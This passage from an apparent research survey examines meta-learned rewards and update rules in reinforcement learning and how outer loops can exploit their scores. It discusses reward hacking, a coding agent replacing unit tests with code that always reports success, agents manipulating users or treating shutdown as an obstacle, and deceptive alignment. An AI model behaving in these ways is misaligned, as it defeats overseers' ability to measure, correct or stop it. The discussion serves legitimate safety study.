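| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 454 | 16.9 | 18.7 | 19.6 |

FunPRM came first in every row, and overall on the held-out BigCodeBench problems with the four weaker models. Zhang and colleagues credit the reward correction for FunPRM's lead over Skywork-PRM, an existing process reward model, but the two also differ in their training data and in what counts as a step. Removing the correction from FunPRM tests its effect more directly, and this lowered the score on the 131 problems from 80.9% to 80.2%, a difference of one problem. FunPRM is a clear example of a meta-gradient with a trustworthy outer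 signal, but there is hardly any evidence that the meta-gradient helped.

### A shaping bonus for the reward model

In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) adds a learned bonus to the usual reward model, giving $r(x,y) + 0.3\,F(x,y;\eta)$. A small network computes $F$ from a frozen language model's internal representations of the prompt and the response. The published algorithm for this method, MeRLa, fits $F$ to preference pairs from 64 auxiliary tasks, freezes it, and then trains a language model. In effect, $F$ is a second reward model, and it is never updated using a trained policy's results. Chu describes MeRLa as bilevel, with human-feedback training on separate tasks as the inner loop, but the published algorithm contains no such loop.

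The training loss for $F$ also includes a term that spreads out the rewards and another that keeps $F$ close to the form of potential-based shaping, applied to each token and summed over the response. Chu acknowledges that the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same is exact only if $F$ fits this form perfectly.

Even an exact fit would not ensure that the bonus preserves the ranking of responses. With $\gamma = 1$, the bonus is the potential of the finished response minus that of the prompt. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell requires the finished response's potential to be zero, but Chu does not set it to zero, so the bonus can reverse a preference. For example, if two responses have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and the bonus adds 0 and 0.15, their totals are 1.0 and 1.05. If the potential were set to zero, every response to a prompt would get the same bonus. That would have no effect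 in GRPO, the training method Chu mainly uses, because GRPO rewards each response according to how it compares with others sampled for the same prompt. So if the bonus helps, it does so by changing which responses score highest.

Chu trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GRPO, with a related method called DAPO, and with GRPO plus the bonus, averaging three runs of each.

| Benchmark | What decides the score | GRPO | DAPO | GRPO with bonus |
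|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (% of comparisons won) | GPT-4-Turbo | 84.3 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | Usually a language model | 8.58 | 8.81 | 9.14 |
| MATH (% correct) | Known answers | 44.5 | 47.8 | 53.4 |
| IFEval (% correct) | Instructions a program can check | 74.8 | 77.3 | 81.2 |

The bonus still helped when Chu replaced the standard reward model with better ones, although the gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 6.5 points to between 3.5 and 4.2.

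The judge in the first row is an AI, and the base reward model learned from UltraFeedback, a collection of feedback from another AI, so the judge is less independent of the training than a human panel would be. If both AIs favour the same style, training towards that style raises the score whether or not people like it. MATH and IFEval do not have this problem, so gains there are better evidence of real improvement. However, Chu does not list the 64 auxiliary tasks, so some may resemble the benchmarks.

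Chu also claims that the trained models show no reward hacking, because their responses used 23% more varied phrasing and GPT-4 rated them higher on every quality, including honesty and safety. This evidence doesn't rule out reward hacking, since a model can find varied ways to please a judge. A more direct test would track the learned reward and an independent measure through training, and check whether the reward keeps rising after the independent measure stops. Chu's explanation of how the method works is also inconsistent. The method is supposed to spread the rewards out, but the shaped rewards had a lower standard deviation (0.35) than the original ones (0.80).

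### Update rules discovered on language models

Few update rules appear to have been discovered on language models, and the known searches start from GRPO. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), language model agents proposed 63 variants of it. The best scored 52.5 overall on the test benchmarks, 4.6 points above the original. Some variants change how GRPO scales rare successes. Others let the model learn when every response in a group is wrong, a case where GRPO gets no signal because it compares responses within the group.

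Different variants came first on different benchmarks, and the differences may be partly due to chance. The best score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, was 56.7%, or 17 correct. If a model has an even chance on each problem, its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Comparing 64 algorithms also makes it more likely that the top score is partly due to chance.

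*LLMZero* (2026) keeps the update rule fixed and has an agent adjust its settings during training. At each checkpoint, the agent examines how training is going and changes several settings together, such as the learning rate, the KL penalty and the length of responses. On four tasks, this gave results 6% to 15% better than a grid search. The limits on response length and on the number of responses only grew during training, while the learning rate and the KL penalty mostly went up and down. A single fixed value for each setting would therefore suit some stages of training poorly.

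The compute and memory required are a plausible reason why nobody has published a language-model counterpart of DiscoRL. Evolved Policy Gradients trained 1.28 million agents from scratch. If each were a language model that needed one hour on eight GPUs, the search would take about 10 million GPU-hours. Meta-gradients need fewer runs but more memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a standard optimiser, storing the state after each update takes about 96 gigabytes, so a window of five updates needs nearly half a terabyte. FunPRM avoids most of this memory use by differentiating through one step and training only a small set of added weights. Agents that rewrite GRPO need only dozens of training runs, because they start from an algorithm that already works.

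## Can the outer loop exploit the score it is judged by?

An outer loop can only optimise an estimate of the outer objective, computed from a limited number of runs on a limited set of tasks. A change to $\eta$ can therefore raise the measured score without improving the agents. This is a *meta-level Goodhart effect*, named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise it. The effect can occur even when the designer has stated the goal correctly, because the estimate can still be wrong.

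| Cause | Why the score is too high | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores | The winning candidate was partly lucky | Rerun it with new random seeds |
| Too few tasks or learners | $\eta$ fits details of the ones used in tuning | Test it on tasks and learners that tuning did not use |
| Too short a window | The harm comes after the measurement ends | Keep training past the window |
| A learner that changes its own test conditions | The learner's behaviour makes its later data easier | Test it on data that its behaviour did not affect |

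Short windows explain the short-horizon bias in learning-rate schedules and the collapse of EPG's agents when they trained past its tuning horizon.

### The best of 64 candidates

Suppose the outer loop trains one agent with each of 64 candidate rewards and keeps the reward with the highest score. The candidates' true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Luck adds an independent error to each score, also normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2} = 1.41\sigma$. The highest of 64 normally distributed numbers is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about $2.34 \times 1.41\sigma = 3.3\sigma$ above average. Quality and luck contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the winner's lead is luck, and its true quality is only about $1.7\sigma$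 above average.

Training $k$ agents with each candidate and averaging their scores divides the variance of the error by $k$, and the share of the winner's lead that is real becomes $k/(k+1)$. The last three rows of the table show different ways to use the same 1,024 training runs.

| Candidates | Runs for each | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | $3.3\sigma$ | $1.7\sigma$ |
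| 64 | 16 | $2.4\sigma$ | $2.3\sigma$ |
| 256 | 4 | $3.2\sigma$ | $2.5\sigma$ |
| 1,024 | 1 | $4.6\sigma$ | $2.3\sigma$ |

Testing 1,024 candidates once finds as good a reward as testing 64 candidates 16 times, but the winner's score is twice its true quality. With this kind of noise, a wider search makes the reported score less accurate without making the chosen reward worse.

Rare flukes are more damaging. Suppose one run in 50 also gets an accidental bonus of $10\sigma$. With 64 candidates and one run each, there is a 73% chance that at least one gets the bonus, in which case a candidate with the bonus almost always wins. That winner's true quality is on average only about $0.25\sigma$ above that of a random candidate.

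### Rewards that fit one learner

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied rewards that people tune by hand, where the designer acts as the outer loop. They used a version of the hunger and thirst task from the 2009 experiments. The outer objective was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each number could take nine values, and 5,196 rewards remained after removing those that obviously encouraged the wrong behaviour.

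Booth and colleagues trained 10 Q-learning agents with each reward and ranked the rewards by the agents' total performance during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by human experts. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

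| What changed | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

With a correlation of 0.07, the two settings rank two randomly chosen rewards in the same order only about 54% of the time. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 new runs at each setting, agents trained with this reward spent about 94,000 steps not hungry with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99.

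Noise probably accounts for part of the disagreement, since averages over only 10 agents are imprecise, which would lower the correlation even if the true rankings were identical. Booth and colleagues reran some of the most extreme cases with new agents and the differences remained significant, so rewards do overfit to particular learners. It is less certain how common this is, and ranking the same rewards twice under the same settings would help to show it.

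The reruns also provide a real example of selection. Booth and colleagues chose one reward because agents trained with it did very well with Double DQN and very badly with A2C, averaging 232,055 and 107 over 10 runs. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, judging by the midpoints of the reported intervals, so the gap shrank by almost half.

This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' learned reward transferring to Q-learning agents, because a reward can help a second learner without being one of the best rewards for it.

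Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 counted as having overfitted, meaning that one of their discarded rewards beat their final choice by 20,000 steps on at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is loose because people tried four rewards on average, so a discarded reward had many chances to win on one algorithm even if the final choice was the best overall.

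The experts' rewards also show the effect of too few tasks. Food and water were in different corners of the grid, and the layout changed every time an expert trained an agent. The final rewards made the right policy optimal 83% of the time when the corners were adjacent, but only 47% of the time when they were opposite. One expert gave the agent 0.5 for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far away, the best policy under this reward was to stay hungry and keep drinking. A third of the layouts put food and water in opposite corners, so an expert who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout.

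### A learner that changes its own test

A system that recommends news articles can become better at predicting what people will click by learning more about its users, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning algorithms change users in this way. They found that adding an outer loop can cause this behavior even when the inner learner's objective stays the same.

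Their simplest reinforcement learning test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should consider only the current reward and always defect. Defecting is the intended behaviour because cooperation increases reward only by changing the agent's future situation, which represents the kind of influence a designer would want to rule out.

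Ordinary policy gradient agents learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it ranks the agents by their reward on the interval's last step, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes the learning rates. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated. An agent that has just cooperated starts the next step in a better position, so it tends to score well and be copied. A different outer loop, which used a policy gradient to maximise the total reward over each interval, also produced cooperation, but only when intervals were longer than one step.

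In a larger test, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users who saw articles that interested them came back more often. Over 20 trials, recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner, and both the mix of users and their interests changed faster. The audience usually ended up with only one type of user. When recommenders were compared at the same accuracy, the outer loop caused more change above 60% and less below it.

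The simulation was built to let recommendations change users, so it does not show how much real recommenders change them. The outer loops also tuned learning rates or copied whole agents, rather than tuning a reward or a loss. A learned reward could plausibly have the same effect. If the outer loop judges the learned reward by accuracy over a whole lifetime, that reward could come to pay a recommender for showing articles that make users predictable. Even without an outer loop, 10 of 30 Q-learning agents learned to cooperate in the cooperation game, though only from specially arranged starting conditions.

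The two-answer example for PARL has the same structure. A model that keeps giving some worse answers lowers the loss because it produces more pairs that people can rank.

### When a higher score brings a worse result

In the selection example, the noise makes the score too optimistic, but a wider search still finds better rewards. A score with a systematic error can make further optimisation harmful. Suppose an agent has three hours to make items. A useful item takes two hours and a useless one takes one. The designer wants useful items, but the score counts both kinds equally.

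If the agent starts with nothing and improves its score by the steepest route, it makes more of both kinds at the same rate until one useful and one useless item fill the three hours, for a score of 2. It can then raise the score only by making fewer useful items, each of which takes as long as two useless ones. It ends with three useless items and a score of 3, so the number of useful items rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

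*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the same thing happens in Markov decision processes. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. The possible sets of frequencies form a shape with flat sides, which act like the three-hour limit in the example. Away from the sides, raising the proxy reward also raises the true reward, provided the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When optimisation reaches a side, it has to change direction, and the true reward may then fall.

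They tested how often this happens on grids, random environments with up to 512 states, and tree-shaped environments. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make progressively worse proxies. They optimised each proxy with increasing strength. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They used an exact planning method, so noisy learning cannot explain the drops. The percentage depends on the random rewards they chose and counts every drop, however small.

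These experiments had no outer loop. When an outer loop tunes a reward, a small change to $\eta$ can cause a large jump in the agent's behaviour, so the search may follow a very different path. The 19.3% therefore does not estimate how often tuning a reward will backfire.

More recent evidence comes from methods in which a language model writes reward functions as code, trains a policy with each, and revises them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such methods on simulated robots. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, but two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much reward. A search that selects on this score could therefore favour hopping as much as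 walking, although the benchmark's reward may misstate the goal as well as measure it badly.

### A reward that is high everywhere

An agent that could choose its own reward might simply make every state extremely rewarding, which *Subjective functions* describes as perpetual bliss. In the two-action example used for LIRPG, something similar would happen if the outer loop tuned the two learned rewards to maximise the learned reward that the agent collects. At the start, when the agent picks each action half of the time, the gradient is +0.5 for both rewards, and they would rise together without limit. The agent's update depends only on the difference between them, so it would keep choosing at random while its score kept improving.

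When the outer loop maximises the outer reward instead, raising both rewards by the same amount gains nothing. A reward that is equally high everywhere leaves the agent untrained, so it performs badly on the task. *Subjective functions* compares this with natural selection, in which an animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs would not live long.

Tying the outer loop to task performance works only if the score can distinguish a trained agent from an untrained one. If no agent has yet found any outer reward, every candidate scores zero, including a constant reward or loss, so the outer loop has no basis for rejecting it. Tying the outer loop to task performance also doesn't correct errors in the score itself.

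*Subjective functions* proposes another protection, in which an agent chooses goals by its expected prediction error, the difference between the return it can get and its own estimate of that return. If every state is highly rewarding, the agent soon learns to expect this, and the difference falls to zero. The agent could keep its errors large by learning slowly, but it would lose value if the objective also includes ordinary value. This proposal is theoretical. Chu's method includes a term that spreads out the rewards, partly for the same reason, to stop the bonus from collapsing to a constant.

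### Defences with measured effects

The most direct defence is to test on tasks that the outer loop did not use. In a small example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, researchers improved an existing reward-writing method by trying 24 configurations on four robot manipulation tasks. They then compared two versions of the result with six published methods on 21 tasks. The new versions ranked first and second, even when the comparison excluded the four tuning tasks or all seven tasks used during development, so their gains did not come only from fitting the tuning tasks. Many ideas from earlier methods did less well in the same framework. Of 30 design choices tested on nine tasks and up to three methods, only four clearly helped.

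If a designer tests 64 finalists on the same held-out tasks and keeps the best, its score on those tasks is biased upward, as in the selection example. An unbiased estimate requires another set of tasks that was not used for the selection.

Varied environments make it harder for a flawed reward to do well during tuning. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested a method that chooses which environments to show the designer next, using a simulated designer with a known true reward. From six starting environments, the method recovered better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing the ones that seemed most difficult. Some useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars that exposed a reward that made the self-driving car crash. GROOVE's results for learned update rules also suggest that well-chosen environments help more than a larger number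 of random ones.

Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below $\sin\theta$ times the size of the proxy reward. Here $\theta$ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward, not the agent's parameters. In the example with the three hours, the true angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1.0. The proxy reward rises by 1.41 per unit of change at first and by 0.45 after the hours run out, so the rule stops with one useful item. If the designer wrongly believed the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would be 0.37, and the agent would go on to make only useless items.

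In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule has to stop as soon as any reward within the assumed angle could start to fall, even if the true reward would keep rising. Stopping the search early is the wrong remedy for the simple noise in the selection example, since testing more candidates still finds better rewards.

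To address the problem of a learner changing its own test conditions, Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to the next learner to arrive. In the cooperation game, this reduced cooperation almost to its level without an outer loop, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time with 10 learners and one-step intervals. The method did not work in the news simulation because the copies drifted apart, so the best recommendation in one copy could be wrong in another.

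### Defences that rest mostly on argument

LIRPG bounds its learned reward with a tanh, which should also keep a single extreme value from dominating an update. But a bounded reward can still favour the wrong behaviour. Dividing every reward by 100 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so a small reward for riding in circles can mislead an agent as much as a large one. EPG instead limits the influence of extreme outer scores by ranking them, which may protect better against lucky runs than bounding the reward does.

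Restricting what the outer loop can tune, as LPG and LPO do, should make it less likely to fit quirks of the tuning tasks. LPO's drift function did well on bodies it was not tuned on, which is consistent with this idea, but a proper test would also tune an unrestricted rule on the same body with the same budget.

Rewards with few parameters can still overfit to particular learners. Booth and colleagues' rewards did, although they had only four numbers and could not depend on where the agent was. Booth and colleagues suggest tuning the reward together with the algorithm and its settings, instead of fixing the reward first. That might find a better combination, but the reward would still be tuned to one learner. To find a reward that works for several learners, the outer loop would probably have to score each candidate on several of them, which multiplies the number of training runs.

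## Does learning the reward remove the problem of specifying goals, or move it?

The measurement failures in the previous section can happen even when the designer has stated the right goal, but designers also state wrong goals. A designer who tunes a reward must still state a goal, because the outer loop needs an objective. Tuning helps if that objective is easier to get right than the reward the designer would otherwise have written.

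### What the designer no longer has to write

Specifying an outer objective is sometimes much easier than writing the reward by hand. In the Key-Box world, the outer objective only has to give each box a value. The outer loop found a reward that gets agents to fetch the key first, which agents trained on the outer reward never learned to do. A designer writing that reward by hand would have to know that the key matters, decide how much reward to give for it, and make sure that an agent could not collect that reward repeatedly.

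Sorg and colleagues write that the designer's goals "must be translated into goals for the autonomous agent". The best translation depends on how far the agent can plan, what it can observe and how long it has to learn. A person designing the reward by hand would have to account for all of this in advance. An outer loop instead learns the translation from the agent's behaviour, and PGRD and LIRPG keep revising it while the agent acts.

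In the LIRPG paper, Zheng and colleagues note that chess and Go have wins and losses, and Atari games have a score, but there may be no clear reward for satisfying people, or for a system that should save energy, handle a lot of work and respond quickly all at once. A learned reward can help an agent that rarely wins at chess, but someone still has to decide how much delay is worth a unit of energy before the outer loop can start. They call the outer reward "the ultimate measure of performance we care about improving".

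Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, sketch a way to handle goals that only a person can judge. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's reported satisfaction then adjusts how the network combines them. They describe this as a bilevel process that "optimises user feedback as the top-level goal", and in a footnote they identify the adjustable part with an intrinsic reward. User feedback is therefore the outer objective, and the combined signals are the agent's reward. The advantage is that people need to give feedback only occasionally, while the agent can learn from the signals all the time.

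They also argue that people should judge results rather than plans. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was good, but an expert reading the recipe has to guess, and an agent trained on those guesses cannot discover a recipe that the expert undervalues. This is a good argument for one outer objective over another, whether or not the reward is learned. The bilevel proposal takes up a few paragraphs and includes no algorithm or experiment.

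### What someone still has to choose

Zheng and colleagues' algorithm for learning a reward over many lifetimes starts from a task distribution and a distribution of untrained policies, both of which someone has to supply. Someone also chooses the lifetime length and the outer objective, which Zheng and colleagues say can vary "depending on the definition of what a good reward function is".

These choices shape what the agent ends up pursuing, although they look like technical settings. In Random ABC, scoring single episodes instead of lifetimes produced a reward that discouraged trying the uncertain object. In Sorg's fishing world, a slightly longer lifetime changed the best reward from one that favored worms to one that favored fish. A designer may pick such settings for convenience without noticing that they are part of the goal.

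A learned reward also adds a step between the designer's goal and the agent's behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) provides terms for this kind of gap. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is also a search, and the *base objective* is the measure it uses to select among possible systems. If training produces a system that is itself an optimizer, that system's internal objective is called the *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is found by training rather than written by programmers, and it needs to agree with the base objective only on situations that came up in training.

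In their example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent may skilfully go to the furniture. Once training ends, the agent's actions no longer depend on the base objective, so no penalty corrects this behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with optimizers that nobody planned, and they set aside systems that designers deliberately tune to be good optimizers. A PGRD agent still fits their definition closely. It searches through plans using the learned reward as its objective, and that objective was selected using the outer reward. The two rewards differ by design, because the learned reward has to make up for the agent's limits.

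With a learned reward, mismatches can arise in three places. The outer objective may not match what the designer wants, the learned reward may not match the outer objective, and an agent that learns a policy instead of planning may come to pursue something other than the reward that trained it. Training directly on the outer objective avoids the second mismatch. Learning the reward is worth this extra risk if it lets the designer use a simpler outer objective that is closer to what they want.

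*Risks from Learned Optimization* is a conceptual paper without experiments, and it describes the conditions under which training produces optimizers as very poorly understood. That uncertainty does not apply to the gap between an outer objective and a learned reward, because the outer loop always creates that gap.

### An illustration: the faulty food counter

In this invented example, a designer wants a foraging agent to eat worms and uses an electronic counter as the outer reward. Each trip starts at a nest and lasts six steps. A worm lies two steps to the left, and eating it adds 1 to the counter. A one-way corridor to the right leads to a floor plate six steps away. The plate has a faulty wire, so stepping on it adds 10 even though there is no worm there.

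The agent has an accurate model but plans only three steps ahead, so it scores left at 1 and right at 0. If it always took the higher-scoring action, it would never reach the plate. PGRD needs some randomness to get a gradient, and with $\tau = 3$ the agent goes right on 4.7% of trips.

Now PGRD tunes one reward weight, a bonus for entering the corridor, which starts at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, the trace does not decay within a trip, $\lambda$ is 0, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, and each round averages over many trips. If $p$ is the probability of going right, each round changes the bonus by

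$$\alpha\,\tau\,p(1-p)(10-1) = 2.7\,p(1-p)$$

| Round | Bonus for the corridor | Trips to the right | Counter per trip | Worms per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.7% | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 20.5% | 2.84 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.66 | 87.9% | 8.91 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 2.09 | 96.3% | 9.67 | 0.04 |

After seven rounds, the counter has risen almost sevenfold, but the agent eats one worm in about 27 trips. PGRD has increased the outer return, as its convergence theorem guarantees. Rerunning the agent with new random seeds would not reveal the problem, because the plate gives the same false reading every time.

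### When an agent's limits protect the designer

Before tuning, the agent's short planning horizon protected the designer from the fault. This worked only because the planner could reach the worm but not the fault, and nothing compensated for its limited horizon. PGRD is designed to compensate for such limits. The bonus at the corridor's entrance let a three-step planner benefit from information about a payoff six steps away.

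Krueger and colleagues observed the same effect in an experiment with a cooperation game. A discount factor of 0 limited their agents to maximizing immediate reward, but adding an outer loop often removed that limit.

A designer can keep the protection by giving the outer loop the same limit as the agent, so that PGRD credits a decision only with counter readings from the next three steps. The corridor then earns 0 and the worm earns 1, so the bonus falls by 0.014 in the first round and keeps falling. But this outer loop would also turn the agent away from a corridor with ten real worms at the end, and finding distant worms was one reason to tune the reward.

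An agent's limits can also falsely reassure its designer. While the shortsighted agent foraged, the counter matched the number of worms on 95% of trips, so a designer watching that agent could easily have thought the counter reliable. A planner that looked six steps ahead would have headed for the plate from the start, when the designer was more likely to be watching.

### Silver and Sutton against Byrnes

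Byrnes (2025), who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, replied to Silver and Sutton in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes agrees that powerful AI is heading toward such agents, but argues that the bilevel proposal would not make them safe.

At the lower level, an agent that maximises signals such as steps and sleep can attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker or drug the user. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam result can bribe the examiner. Byrnes takes the proposal to mean that a small learner inside the reward function sets the weights on perhaps 100 such signals, guided by buttons marked "good" and "bad". If every setting of the weights leads a capable agent to do something dangerous, it does not matter how well the small learner chooses among them. Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional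 snake pit". If the feedback is itself the agent's reward, as Silver and Sutton's footnote suggests, the agent can gain by forcing or manipulating the user into giving good feedback.

Byrnes supports the claim that every setting is dangerous by giving examples and challenging readers to propose a reward that cannot be gamed. This is not a proof, and the examples assume an agent that can coerce people. Byrnes also acknowledges that the preprint is vague and that this reading of it may be wrong.

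The faulty counter fails in a different way. The set of possible rewards included a good one, with a bonus of 0, and the agent started with it. The outer loop moved the agent away from that reward because the counter gave others a higher score. So a bad outer objective can do harm even if Byrnes is wrong about the snake pit.

Silver and Sutton's main reply to such worries is that the reward can change. If an agent told to maximise paperclips began to alarm people, signs of their concern would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and adjust them when someone games the system. They add that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that agents that do not reason in human ways may be harder to interpret.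 They expect the slowness of physical experiments to act as a brake.

Both sides therefore agree that the problem of specifying goals remains in the user's feedback. They disagree about whether people can correct the mistakes in time, which depends on what the designer can check, change and read.

### Can anyone check the outer result?

Learned rewards have their best results on tasks where a program outside the agent computes the score, such as Atari games and simulated robots. Such a score is useful only if the agent cannot alter how it is computed. Byrnes describes a case, studied at Google DeepMind, in which a coding agent could score highly by replacing the unit tests for its code with code that always reports success.

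User satisfaction is harder on both counts. The recommenders in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, for example, changed their own audience.

A small independent check can reveal that a measurement is misleading, if someone can make the check. In round 5 of the illustration, a designer who watched 20 randomly chosen trips would expect to see two or three worms eaten while the counter rose by about 180. This check is easy because anyone can count worms. For a goal like a user's health in 20 years, the trustworthy measurement comes too late, so the outer loop has to use a stand-in such as heart rate. The designer then faces nearly the same problem of specifying the goal as before.

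### Does the reward keep changing after deployment?

Silver and Sutton's reply assumes that it does. Many of the methods in this literature instead freeze $\eta$ when tuning ends.

| Method | Does $\eta$ keep changing for a new agent? | How the outer reward reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| PGRD | Yes, at every step | Through changes to its reward |
| LIRPG | Yes, after every policy update | Directly, and through changes to its reward |
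| Lifetime reward (Zheng and colleagues) | No | As an input to the reward network |
| Evolved Policy Gradients, on four of seven task families | No | It doesn't |
| Disco103 | No | As an input to the update rule |

An Evolved Policy Gradients agent that learns without reward keeps pursuing whatever goal the loss contains, even if it scores badly. Zheng and colleagues' lifetime reward is an intermediate case, because the reward network receives the outer rewards as input and can respond to them, but only in ways it learned during tuning.

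Continued tuning allows correction, but it may be slow. Suppose the designer repairs the plate after round 7 of the illustration, so that stepping on it adds nothing. The bonus now changes by $-0.3\,p(1-p)$ per round. The agent took only seven rounds to go wrong, but it takes about 37 to go left on half of its trips and about 65 to return to its original behaviour, because it goes left so rarely that it gathers little evidence that left is better. Continued tuning also caused the problem, since a reward frozen with a bonus of 0 would never have led the agent to prefer the plate. However, freezing the reward with a bonus of 2.09 would keep sending the agent there after the repair.

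A more capable agent might also interfere with the correction. In what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop", people now train the agent, see what it does, change the reward if necessary, and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while. It would fail once agents plan well enough to treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle, because hiding the problem would then be part of a good plan. Updates made afterward also come too late for some actions, such as an agent copying itself elsewhere or editing its own reward function.

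In an analysis they call speculative, Hubinger and colleagues describe a related failure called deceptive alignment. An agent with the wrong mesa-objective might learn that training will change it if it scores badly, and so behave well until it expects training to stop. Continued tuning then gives the agent a reason to keep behaving well, but may not change what it pursues. An update after a failed attempt at deception might even make the agent better at avoiding detection.

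The experiments on learned rewards cannot settle this part of the disagreement, because an agent foraging on a 3 × 3 grid has no representation of the outer loop and so cannot plan to circumvent it.

### Can anyone read the learned reward?

A learned reward is at least separate from the policy, so the designer can compute its value in any situation without running the agent. By contrast, no one knows where to find a goal that arises inside a trained policy. In the illustration, computing the reward would reveal a bonus of 2.09 for entering a corridor that contains no worms.

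However, a strange reward is not a reliable sign of a fault. Sorg's foraging agent, which could see only part of its environment, did better with a tuned reward that gave far less weight to eating than to visiting places it had not been recently. Under PGRD's representation theorem, a good reward table can even penalise the better move to cancel an error in the agent's model. A designer who rejected every reward that looked unlike the goal would therefore reject some that work.

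Larger learned rewards are harder to check. Metoyer's reward had only twelve parameters, yet its two best versions still suggested different things about what mattered in the task. Zheng and colleagues' lifetime reward depends on the agent's whole history, so it has far too many possible inputs to check them all.

Watching an agent may not reveal the goal it has learned. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, which the agent actually uses, from the behavioural objective, which its behaviour appears to serve. In mazes where the doors are the only red things, an agent that pursues doors behaves the same as one that pursues red things. To tell them apart, a designer has to test the agent where the two goals would lead to different behaviour, which requires some idea of what the wrong goal might be.

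### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Sorg's framework for the optimal reward problem assumes a designer with correct preferences and an agent with limits. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes that the designer is limited. The agent treats the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, given the environments the designer had in mind.

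Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote, and let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the behaviour that these weights produce in the training environment $\tilde M$. The probability that the designer really wants weights $w$ is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

where $P(w)$ is the agent's prior belief and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. A candidate $w$ is therefore likely if the written reward serves it well compared with the alternatives.

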